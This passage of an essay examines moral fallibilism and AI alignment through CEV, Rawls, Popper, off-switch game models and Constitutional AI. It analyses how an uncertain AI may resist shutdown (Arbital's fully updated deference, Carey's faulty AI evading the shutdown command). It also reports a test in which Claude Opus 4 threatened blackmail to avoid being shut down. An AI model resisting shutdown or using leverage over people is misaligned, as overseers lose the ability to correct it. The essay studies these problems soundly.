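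Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought an AI following CEV should give humanity "emergency first aid" but not make its decisions, and that people "should invent our own philosophies" without asking the AI for answers. He hoped it would set a few simple background rules, and that people would vote directly on their future once they were wise enough. Such an AI would leave most learning to the people who have to live with the results. But he kept these limits out of the initial dynamic because he thought his guesses might be wrong. They would apply only if humanity's extrapolated wishes included them, so his reply to Dewey is partly a prediction about what CEV would output.

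If there is a best way for people to live, the AI might find it before anybody has lived that way. Dewey's argument would still give people a reason to want to find it for themselves, but that reason could be weaker than the reason to prevent a disaster. If there is no best way, the extrapolation has to stop somewhere, and the result describes one path that people might have taken. Acting on that result would also help to make it true, because people brought up under the AI's arrangements might come to approve of them, and their approval would look like confirmation. This danger is one reason Arbital gives for not simply asking what civilisation will think in a thousand years. Several recent writers on alignment have therefore given up the search for an endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent final state, and aims for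 many people to pursue different, changing goals.

### Reasons that people can reject

Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that justification is argument addressed to people who disagree with us, or to ourselves when we are undecided. On this view, somebody has to give people reasons for a policy, and they have to be free to reject those reasons, even if they would accept the policy if they were better informed.

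Yudkowsky held a strict version of this view about human beings. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought any looser rule would be unsafe because people are too bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. But he didn't apply the rule to a superintelligence. He could see little moral difference between a genie that shot Fred and one that explained his wish was deadly, then granted it because he insisted.

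The genie example is persuasive because Fred doesn't want to die and the genie knows it. It is less clear what the AI should do when Fred opposes a law he thinks unjust and already understands its consequences, because he has to obey the law even if a better-informed Fred might support it.

A defender of CEV can point out that Rawls also relied on an imaginary choice. He thought that principles chosen behind the veil of ignorance would be fair, though nobody has ever stood behind it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and CEV seems open to the same complaint. But readers of Rawls can follow his argument, object to how he set up the choice and reject his conclusion, as Harsanyi did. Rawls offered the imaginary choice to citizens as a reason, and they still had to decide.

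In CEV, the AI's reasoning would normally stay hidden. Yudkowsky guessed that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves. He also insisted that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. These precautions against worshipping a machine are sensible, but they strengthen the Rawlsian objection, because the AI would have enormous power over people without giving them any reason to accept its use of that power.

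Rawls also thought that the ideal of having considered every argument was out of reach. An advocate of CEV can likewise call it an unreachable limit that the AI only tries to approach. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) replies that this changes little, because the ideal takes precedence over people's actual views either way. The AI would be acting on its own estimate of the ideal, and people who disagreed could not inspect the ideal to show that the estimate was wrong.

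The natural reply is that the extrapolation is an estimate people can correct. Yudkowsky wrote that when the results became too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He expected CEV to contain its own escape hatch: "If we scream, the rules change". Fred's protest would then be evidence that the AI had misjudged him. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and might try perhaps three versions before giving up, which would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

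These safeguards would catch some disasters, but they don't answer Rawls very well. The Last Judge is one person whose verdict everybody else would have to live with. The judge would also have to tell a moral catastrophe from moral progress that looks shocking. Yudkowsky observed that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Blackstone might well have rejected the Act of 1882 if he had seen it. Arbital describes the same dilemma for the ancient Greeks. If they look at the result, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't look, an error in the program may destroy them.

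People would also eventually lose the power to correct the AI. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must at some point set it irrevocably in motion. After that, a protest would change the rules only if the AI judged that people would still endorse the protest on reflection. The AI might judge well, but the protesters could not overrule it themselves.

If everyone would accept the same answer after enough reflection, the Rawlsian objection is that even a correct policy may wrong people if nobody justifies it to them, not that the AI has the wrong answer. How much this matters depends on the policy. An AI that stopped an engineered plague could justify this in a sentence, but one that redesigned marriage would owe people a much fuller justification.

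The objection is much stronger if reflection could lead to several answers, as Rawls thought it might. Fred may then reject the AI's choice without making a mistake, and the AI or its designer has picked one acceptable view over another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. Such a goal would be the kind of fixed end that Dewey attacked in *Human Nature and Conduct*. *Societal and technological progress* suggests asking "How can we live together?" instead. Rawls asked that too, although he thought fairness limited the answers. CEV can handle the objection if the AI stays out of matters on which reflective people would differ, but Fred has to trust the AI's judgment about which matters those are.

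### Tomorrow's knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against historicism, by which he meant the belief that social scientists can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his reasoning. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that if we could now predict what people will know in the future, we would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge. A person in 1957 who could have described exactly how the internet would work would already have had much of the idea. Since the growth of knowledge affects the course of history, Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

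CEV seems to require the same impossible feat. What people would want if they knew more depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, including moral ideas. To predict what people would think of marriage after more reflection, the AI would have to know arguments about marriage that nobody has made.

Popper's argument allows some predictions about future opinions. A doctor can predict that a patient will stop taking a remedy once he learns that it doesn't work, because she already knows what he will learn. A pollster may predict roughly how many people will change their minds without knowing which argument will persuade them. Under CEV, the AI has to work out what people would think if their views changed in the right ways, rather than what they will actually think. Arbital points out that in a thousand years people might have wrecked their own minds by accident, so their opinions then would be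 no guide. CEV avoids the historicist's belief that history has a direction, but the AI still has to know what the better-informed people would have learned.

The strongest reply is that the AI might know much more than the people whose views it predicts. Popper's contradiction arises only if someone claims to predict knowledge she doesn't have. A physics teacher can predict what her pupils will learn next year because she already knows it. Arbital's definition fits this reply well, since it uses the AI's own knowledge as the standard for being informed.

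The reply works for anything the AI already knows, but not for what it will discover later, because it can't anticipate its own future ideas any more than Popper could anticipate his. So a more capable predictor pushes the limit further away without removing it. Popper's argument also suggests that the danger is that the AI might be very good at predicting what people would think given its present knowledge, but unable to tell how much its next discovery would change.

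Even if the AI knows the facts that people lack, their views may also depend on arguments that somebody has to invent, as the reformers had to develop the argument that sympathy in marriage required equality. If the AI invents such an argument, or runs simulated people who do, it is carrying out a moral inquiry rather than predicting one. Its conclusion may be excellent, but Popper would say that it is still a proposal, and that other people should have a chance to criticise it, preferably people who are likely to make different mistakes from the AI's.

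Long predictions are also likely to go wrong even when each step is reliable. Suppose that people would change their minds twenty times on the way to their reflective view, and the AI predicts each change correctly with a probability of 0.95. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting all twenty right is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Errors along the way would matter little if different routes led to the same view, as Peirce's astronomers reached the same speed of light by different methods, but they would matter a great deal if one early mistake could change the final result.

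The force of Popper's argument therefore depends partly on whether there is an endpoint. If there is one, and most routes lead to it, a capable AI could get close to it despite many errors. It still couldn't prove that it had reached the endpoint, since it would not know what it had yet to learn, so it ought to keep its arrangements easy to undo. Unlike Popper's Utopian planner, an AI following CEV would not need to stop people changing their minds if it kept updating its estimate, though people could still suffer from actions based on an earlier estimate.

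If inquiry has no endpoint, each discovery may change what reflective people would want, and the AI has no final state of knowledge to estimate. It can then aim only at what people would want if they knew what is already known. This more modest target is enough for many purposes. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A helper can decide to bring something else knowing only that the juice is poisonous and that the person doesn't want to die.

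## Can an AI treat its own objective as provisional, and what does that cost?

An AI that estimates what people would want given present knowledge has to expect its estimate to change. Its designers could allow for this by making it uncertain about its objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed such a design in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them ultimately from what people do.

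Such a machine might have a reason to defer to people, that is, to let them correct or stop it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when uncertainty gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch the robot off.

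Suppose an AI runs a woman's household and could sell her old piano while she is out. The sale is worth +10 to her if she would be glad to see the piano go, and −10 if she is fond of it. Keeping the piano is worth 0. The AI assigns probability p to her being glad. She knows which is true, and will stop the sale if she is fond of the piano.

If the AI sells without asking, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it asks first, the sale goes through only when she is glad, so the expected value is 10p. When p is at least 0.5, selling without asking is at least as good as doing nothing, and asking first has an expected value 10(1 − p) higher than selling without asking.

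| Probability she is glad (p) | Sell without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

When p is below 0.5, the AI would otherwise leave the piano alone, and asking gains 10p. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compared this to a theorem that someone making a decision should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first.

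The result depends on the robot's uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more makes the robot less useful. In their model, the robot helped the person most when its uncertainty matched its evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, while an underconfident one wastes the person's time or fails to do things that would help.

### When the person may be wrong

The example assumes that the woman never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The gain from asking then falls to 10(1 − p − e), so the AI should ask only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. This means her error rate has to be below one in ten when p = 0.9, and below one in a hundred when p = 0.99, for asking to be worthwhile.

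Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a robot should not always defer to people. For example, they thought it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that follows every order. Their proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of her.

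*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. An AI can book a hotel for Alice and thinks every value to her from −10 to 90 is equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking raises this only to 40.5, even if she answers accurately, because it prevents only the one booking in ten that she would dislike, which has an average value of −5. But a misleading "no" would lose her a hotel worth 45 on average, so if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, the AI should book without asking.

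Answers can mislead because the AI mishears them, or because people lie about what they want, even to themselves. Neth adds that the AI might still choose to hear Alice's answer, since information is useful, but it wouldn't agree to be bound by it. He also argues that uncertainty helps designers less than they hoped. They adopted it because nobody could write down people's preferences correctly, but once answers can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on its initial probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

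Later work mostly confirms that an AI's deference to people requires both a suitable kind of uncertainty and a good model of the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the incentive to defer weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. *Human Control* (2023) finds that learning people's preferences ensures obedience to shutdown only in restricted circumstances.

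Asking is also worthwhile only if it burdens her little. If interrupting the woman at work lowers her utility by 0.5, the AI should stop asking about the piano once p passes 0.95.

An AI may even have reason not to ask a person who never makes mistakes, if it has seen something she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI's code suits either the old system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

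On the old system, the right code is worth 3 to her and the wrong code, which crashes the computer, is worth −5. On the new system, the right code is worth 5 and the wrong code is worth −1. If the AI always asks whether to run code she can't inspect, she will say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code written for the old system without asking and asks only about code written for the new one.

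If the AI could tell the human everything it had seen, it could leave every decision to her. But an AI that knows far more than people do could hardly tell them everything, and Garber and colleagues show that limiting communication can make it optimal for the AI to defer less, as can giving the human more information. So an AI that defers because it is ignorant is a poor model for one that knows much more than the people it serves.

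### Why the reason to defer fades

The AI gains less from asking as it becomes more confident. If it starts at p = 0.5 and raises p to 0.99 after years of watching the woman never touch the piano, it gains 98 per cent less by asking. Milli and colleagues saw this in simulations. As their robot learned what the person valued, it obeyed her less and less, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones.

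Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the difficulty begins earlier, while the AI is still uncertain about its objective. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three objectives is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, which is good evidence that the first is wrong. If it shuts down, people will pursue whichever of the other two is right. But it would often do better to avoid shutdown, study people to find out which of the two is right, and then pursue that one itself. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

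According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's institute made Arbital's argument in reply to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

Defenders of Russell's approach can answer that an AI that has learned what people want doesn't need to defer. If the AI is right that the woman would be glad to lose the piano, she is no worse off when it stops asking. A Rawlsian might still object that the decision was hers to make. But if we care only about results, this is a good answer as long as the AI was considering the right objective among others and the evidence led the AI to it. Arbital's objection is strongest when one of these conditions fails.

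### The answer that is not on the list

The AI in these models has a list of possible objectives, assumes that one of them is correct, and learns by moving probability among them. Someone might search the same way for an answer that inquiry is bound to reach. This uncertainty is narrower than a fallibilist's, because a fallibilist also doubts that the right answer is on her list.

Astral Codex Ten caricatures the problem with an AI that announces it will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but admits it isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI may be open to correction about the colour, but that doesn't make it open to correction about making paperclips. The imaginary programmers of 1765, who treated husband and wife as one person, would have had the same problem, because more evidence about the husband would only have made their AI surer of what "the couple"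 wanted.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such a mistake can stop an AI from deferring to people. He considers an AI that follows Russell's approach, except that there is a 10 per cent chance its programmers wrote a plus sign instead of a minus. In half of these cases, the AI values an action at 54 when it is actually worth −50 to people, and it takes the action even if they tell it to shut down. These cases are only 5 per cent of the total, but they lower the expected value by 2.5. The most anyone can gain from the game is 2, so people should expect to lose by using the machine.

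Carey then adds a rule that makes the AI shut down on command, whatever it calculates. People can now get an expected value of 0.9 by taking the safe action and telling the AI to shut down if it errs. This fails if the AI can avoid situations in which the command works, because the faulty AI expects to gain by doing so. Designers might give it exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down, but then any small benefit from avoiding those situations, such as reusing its parts, would be enough to make it avoid them. Carey concludes that an AI would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter before its uncertainty could replace a working off switch, and he thinks that kind of reasoning is computationally infeasible.

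Formal methods can represent some of the fallibilist's doubt. One is the catch-all hypothesis, which the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970, where a person keeps back some probability for "none of the above". The designers of the household AI could make it reserve 2 per cent for a reason against selling the piano that it hasn't thought of, perhaps that the piano belongs to the woman's sister. Then p could never exceed 0.98, and the gain from asking could never fall below 0.2. But the AI can't calculate how likely an unknown reason is, or how much harm it would do, so the designers have to supply both numbers. The AI then keeps asking only because its designers have capped its confidence, and even this fails if she gives wrong answers more than 2 per cent of the time.

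In 2017 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø described a formal theory of a decision-maker who assigns a probability to discovering consequences she can't yet imagine, and a value to those consequences. But the theory treats her expectations as given, and doesn't explain how she could know whether they are reasonable.

A more practical approach is to look for signs that something is missing. Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its list of what a person might care about leaves out something that matters to her, and more obedient when the list includes irrelevant things. They therefore recommend giving it too many possibilities. They also found that a robot using the standard method of picking the preferences that best explain the person's orders should almost always obey her first order. If such a robot is about to refuse that order, it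 has evidence that its list is incomplete and can fall back on obedience. Carey replies that checks of this kind leave the AI exposed to every error they don't cover.

Other kinds of modesty can lead an AI to avoid information. A designer might let the AI say that p is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.99 because it has too little evidence for an exact figure. Neth points out that agents who reason with such ranges sometimes prefer not to receive free information. The same is true of an agent that thinks it might revise its beliefs incorrectly. Any sensible machine would allow for that possibility, because exact revision is often too hard to compute. Neth's examples show that some kinds of self-doubt can make it rational to refuse information, whereas Dewey and Popper assumed that people who doubt themselves will want more of it.

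Arbital proposes a stronger form of self-doubt. The AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its objective will come out wrong, even after accounting for that belief, and that people's attempt to shut it down is a sign of the error. The difficulty is that an ordinary reasoner would take the attempt into account, revise its conclusion, and then trust the new one. Arbital suggests that solving this may require a new idea, and compares it with a puzzle in which Death tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one.

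### What openness costs

People who design an AI, or a constitution for one, also have to decide how long their choice of values should last. Values are locked in when nobody can change them in practice. Lock-in is dangerous if the values are wrong, but staying open to change also has drawbacks, such as slower decisions and the risk that people will abandon good values.

Suppose that locking in the present values is worth 100 if they are right and 20 if they are wrong. Staying open costs 10 in either case, and gives people a probability q of correcting an error if there is one. If they are 80 per cent confident that their values are right, the two choices compare as follows:

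- Locking in is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.
- Staying open is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (20 + 80q) − 10 = 74 + 16q.

Staying open is better only if q is greater than 0.625. Fallibilism alone doesn't settle whether to stay open, because people who admit a one-in-five chance of error can still do better by locking in if they are unlikely to find the error.

Openness can also turn right values into wrong ones. If people lose a correct value with probability d, staying open is worth 64d less, because they lose 80 in the 80 per cent of cases where the starting values were right. Even if they are certain to correct every error (q = 1), d has to stay below about 9 per cent for staying open to be the better choice.

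These thresholds depend on the invented figures, but a more general condition doesn't. Suppose that openness has no drawback except drift. It is then worth having only if 16q is greater than 64d, which means that correction has to be more than four times as likely as drift. The ratio is four because people who are 80 per cent confident in an objective think it four times as likely to be good as bad. At 95 per cent confidence, correction has to be more than nineteen times as likely as drift.

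So it matters a great deal how people's values change. Values that change because the people they harm can complain are more likely to improve than values that change through propaganda or fashion, or because a machine alters people's preferences when that is easier than satisfying them. This supports Popper's advice to protect the means of criticism, but it gives little support to openness of every kind.

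People can also stay open now and lock in later, though they can't do the reverse, and the calculation leaves this out by treating the decision as one they make only once. Suppose that staying open for ten years reduces the value by only 3 and gives a 30 per cent chance of discovering an error if there is one. With q at 0.3, staying open for good would be worth 78.8, which is worse than locking in at once. Waiting ten years and then locking in would be worth 85.8, which is better than both.

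If no error turns up in those ten years, people should be about 85 per cent confident, and waiting another ten is still worthwhile. After twenty years without an error, they should be about 89 per cent confident. A further wait would then gain 2.6 and lose 3, so they should lock in. The reason to stay open fades, as the AI's reason to ask about the piano did, because the calculation treats silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. But silence is good evidence only if people who knew of a fault could have spoken up, so a hundred years of silence under coverture would have shown very little.

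### Choices that cannot be undone

If the woman can get the piano back from the buyer for a fee of 2, a mistaken sale costs her 2 instead of 10. The gain from asking at p = 0.9 then falls from 1 to 0.2, and the AI may reasonably sell without asking and reverse the sale if it was a mistake. Popper preferred small reforms partly because their mistakes are also easier to correct.

Now suppose that the buyer will break the piano up for parts, and that if the woman is fond of it the loss is 500. Even at p = 0.99, the gain from asking is 5, the same as in the first example, when the AI had no idea what she wanted. Asking is also worthwhile as long as she answers wrongly less than about a third of the time, whereas with a loss of 10 the limit was one time in a hundred. So uncertainty gives an AI a lasting reason to defer on serious and permanent choices, if it recognises them as serious.

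Neth uses an example of Russell's to show how an AI might fail to ask people before acting. The AI has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. It is confident that this is the right choice and not quite confident that people's answers will reflect what they want, so it goes ahead without asking. An AI that counted a permanently orange sky as a possible disaster would normally ask. An AI whose list of things people might care about leaves out the colour of the sky is more worrying, because however carefully it calculates, it sees no large loss that would justify the trouble of asking. A rule that the AI must ask before any permanent change would cover this case, because the AI would only need to recognise that the change was permanent, without knowing why anyone might mind.

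Such a rule requires somebody to decide which changes count as irreversible, since nearly everything is permanent in some respect. Nobody can get back an afternoon. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, as if nothing happened in the meantime, but glaciers melt and species die out while people discuss the orange sky. A better rule would compare how much people could still undo after each option, including waiting.

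Neth's other examples of irreversible change are human extinction, the use of a non-renewable resource, and a permanent change in people's preferences. The last is unusual because perhaps nobody will regret it afterwards. People who grew up under an orange sky might like it, and nobody would be left who remembered enough to disagree. Their approval would not show that the choice was good, just as the approval of people brought up under coverture did not show that coverture was good.

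### Whether values fit on one scale

A fallibilist who believes in right answers can accept the scale from 20 to 100, but she will distrust the 80 per cent confidence, and the result is very sensitive to that figure. At 70 per cent, staying open is better if q is above about 0.42. Above 87.5 per cent, locking in is better even if people are certain to correct every error. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of coverture would therefore have locked it in, and many people were at least that sure.

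Someone who denies that there is any endpoint has a deeper objection. In the example, "right" means permanently right, and Dewey would deny that any values are. He could ask how long the present values will probably keep serving people well. If they have a 99 per cent chance of lasting through each decade, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). On this view, confidence that values serve people well now is no reason to lock them in for ever.

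Correction also becomes harder to distinguish from drift. Suppose a society moves over a century from sharing property in marriage to keeping it separate. The change counts as drift under the society's old values and as learning under its new ones. The calculation depends on which it is, and an endpoint would have settled that. Kitcher could still call the change progress if it overcame a problem that the people affected recognised. That test is enough to compare two neighbouring stages, but not to score every possible future on the same scale.

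Dewey would also object to counting openness only as a loss. He valued learning in itself, so a society that keeps reconsidering its values gains something for the 10 it gives up, whether or not it finds a mistake.

Others doubt that all goods can be measured on a single scale, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, for giving up that scale. Someone has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can outweigh even the smallest amount of another. A designer could rank obedience to a shutdown command this way, so that no calculated gain would justify disobeying it. Rawls gave basic liberties a similar priority over economic gains.

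Giving up the single scale also creates problems. If nothing can outweigh openness, a society might have to refuse a cure for a terrible disease because using it would slightly reduce people's freedom to change their minds later. If openness can't be compared with other goods, nobody can say how much delay is too much. Fallibilists who reject the scale still have to make such choices, but without the numerical argument for caution. Their remaining reason for keeping questions open is that it gives people a chance to find their mistakes, and someone who could die of the disease tomorrow may reasonably give that chance little weight.

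## Which AI designs keep values open, and what has been tested?

To correct its moral mistakes, a society needs people who can notice them and a way to act on what they notice. Recent proposals for AI are meant to protect one or both of these, but they differ on what an AI must hold fixed to do so. Researchers have tested only parts of these proposals so far, mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

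### An AI that protects moral inquiry

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI works out where people's reflection would lead and acts on the result. In a recent alternative, the AI protects the conditions people need for reflection and leaves the reflecting to them.

In this design, the AI enforces a set of constraints that also apply to itself. It must not permanently close off options without an extremely strong reason, and people must keep a way to decide together to go back. It must record why values changed, so that later generations can trace and undo the changes. No single agent may hold arbitrary power over others. People must have room to try ways of life that seem pointless to everyone else, and the AI must not steer their moral views. Nobody who has moral standing now may lose it or fall below a minimum level of welfare.

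Within these constraints, the AI spreads its credence over many moral views and assumes no more than it has reason to. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to the view that spouses should own property separately, 0.3 to the view that they should share it, and 0.2 to the view that the husband should control it. Wives then testify about life under a husband's control, and convince the AI that this last view deserves no more than 0.1. Many sets of probabilities would respect that limit. The AI chooses the one that departs least from its earlier probabilities, which means making this sum (the relative entropy) as small as possible:

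Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old probability of each view and qᵢ is the new one. The solution is 0.5625, 0.3375 and 0.1. Separate and shared property both become more probable, but their ratio stays at five to three because the testimony gave no evidence about which of them is better.

The rule is a sensible way to avoid jumping to conclusions, but its results depend on how the designers list the views. An AI with no evidence either way would give separate and shared property a probability of one half each. If the designers had listed three versions of sharing that differed only in who signed the cheques, sharing would get three quarters in total. So the designers need some measure of how similar two moral views are. The rule also never raises a probability of zero, so, as in Russell's design, a view that nobody listed can't gain support.

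Acting on credence spread across several moral views is also difficult. Suppose an AI gives a probability of only 0.01 to a view that values some monument at 10,000, and every other view values it at −10. The expected value is 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 90.1, so the AI builds the monument because of a view it considers 99% likely to be wrong. If no view may value anything at more than 100, the expected value falls to −8.9 and the AI doesn't build it. But the cap also understates the value of anything a view really does regard as supremely important.

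The constraints are the part of the design that is hard to change, and they contain moral judgments. In 1765 no woman sat in Parliament, and under coverture a wife could not sue without her husband's agreement, yet someone might have thought that Parliament, the courts and a lively press already provided what moral inquiry needs. An AI that protected those institutions would have protected what kept coverture in place. The rule that nobody may lose moral standing is attractive because most people cannot imagine that moral progress would require excluding anyone. But if people wrongly decided that some machine could suffer, and gave it a claim on resources that other people needed, the rule would make the mistake very hard to correct.

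Designers also have to choose how much to protect. Protecting today's values in detail also protects today's mistakes, but if designers protect only a procedure, people might follow it faithfully for centuries and end up with values that nobody now would recognise as good. Keeping the AI uncertain doesn't remove this choice, because an AI that gives some credence to almost every view has little ground for objecting when a society drifts from one to another. The design reduces the problem by firmly protecting a few things, such as the welfare floor, that are arguably less controversial than a complete moral theory. It is still a sketch, and engineers would have to solve open problems such as how to stop the AI from influencing the evidence it learns from.

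### Managing disagreement without expecting it to end

An AI that protects inquiry can stay neutral about whether inquiry has an endpoint. Joel Leibo and his co-authors go further in *Societal and technological progress*, the 2025 paper that suggested asking how people can live together. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI designers to plan for it.

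Leibo and his co-authors base their solution on conventions, which are rules that people follow largely because others follow them and object when someone doesn't. People can follow the same convention for different reasons. One person may keep quiet in a library out of respect for learning, and another to avoid being thrown out. In the same way, an AI could follow the rules that suit a particular setting without first deciding which moral theory justifies them. Leibo and his co-authors recommend that an AI behave in ways that fit its context, that communities be able to customise it, that it keep adapting, and that many bodies share authority over it.

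This leaves much more open than extrapolated volition does. The AI doesn't have to estimate what people would think after a thousand years of reflection, and a community that changes its mind can change the AI's behaviour without waiting for the rest of the world. The aim of settling conflicts peacefully stays fixed, as does the division of authority that serves it.

Conventions can be stable and still unjust. Coverture, for example, managed disagreement quite well among the people whose views counted. Rich families used marriage settlements, other families followed the common law, and few of them had to persuade each other of anything. An AI that learned the conventions of an eighteenth-century household would have given the wife's wages to her husband. Shared authority is a partial remedy, because people who lose in one place can appeal to another, as some wives did when they sued in the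 church courts. But somebody has to decide which communities may set their own rules and what they may do to members who want to leave, and people disagree about that too.

Leibo and his co-authors are right that nobody has shown that rational people would converge on the same values. People might still agree on some things, and they have good reason to agree about slavery. A convention against slavery keeps the peace, but it doesn't express the abolitionists' belief that slavery would be wrong even in a society where everyone had got used to it. A designer can give up the assumption of convergence and still let an AI treat a few rules as more than local custom.

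### Who revises the constitution?

Developers already train language models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of principles called a constitution, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, and then on comparisons in which an AI picks the answer that better fits the constitution. Some of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

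*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares this process with the method that Rawls and Daniels described. The raw text a model is first trained on is like a person's unfiltered moral reactions, and the answers that human reviewers prefer are like her considered judgments. The model's settled patterns of behaviour are like principles. The constitution serves as a background theory, along with law, psychology and ethical theory. Developers go back and forth among these until they fit together. Testers also try to provoke bad behaviour, and the cases they find can upset the fit, as a difficult example can upset a person's equilibrium.

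The comparison is weakest on the question of who reflects. Brophy accepts that a model's "judgments" are outputs, not beliefs, and that its "principles" are settings of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the designers can consider whether a principle is mistaken. He gives the example of a 2025 test in which Anthropic's testers led the model Claude Opus 4 to expect that it would be shut down. In some runs, it threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to prevent this. The conflict between the model's conduct and its constitution was a good reason to change the model, but no reason to reconsider whether blackmail is wrong.

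In that case everyone can see which side should give way. In Rawls's method, though, the principle sometimes gives way, and Brophy objects that Constitutional AI doesn't allow for this because the constitution stays fixed while the model adapts to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new versions of the documents that guide their models, so these documents can change. But each company decides when to revise its document and which objections to consider, and a hard case that troubles users doesn't change the document until the company takes it up.

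Brophy also lists constitutional principles both among the moral principles and among the background theories that should test them. Daniels wanted background theories to have independent support so that they could expose a bad principle. Brophy concedes that a constitution lacks such support, because the model receives it from its designers as a set of instructions. Findings from psychology or law could test the principles better, but only if the designers consult them.

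Brophy proposes software that scores how well a model's answers, its constitution and various ethical theories fit together. If a conflict persists, the software triggers a review in which people decide whether to change the constitution. Suppose a constitution tells a model to respect the customs of a user's community, but the model keeps refusing to help husbands take their wives' wages where that is customary. The software could detect the conflict before it led to a scandal. But the score can't show whether the principle or the refusals should change. A company could also raise its score by deleting principles, since a constitution with hardly any content rarely conflicts with anything. Brophy warns that a score may oversimplify the theories it represents. His proposal is best understood as a way to prompt people to reflect, and he doesn't report a test of it.

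A model might be able to do more of the reflecting itself. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies ways for a language model to improve its answers without outside correction. The model answers many questions, then repeatedly picks one and answers it again in light of all its other answers. Over time, it moves towards the set of answers that is most probable as a whole, given what it learned in its original training.

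They illustrate this with sauces. Suppose that 30 per cent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Another 17.5 per cent use mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips, and the rest combine one of those two choices with something else or make neither. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35 per cent to 30, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so a model that favours coherence will choose it.

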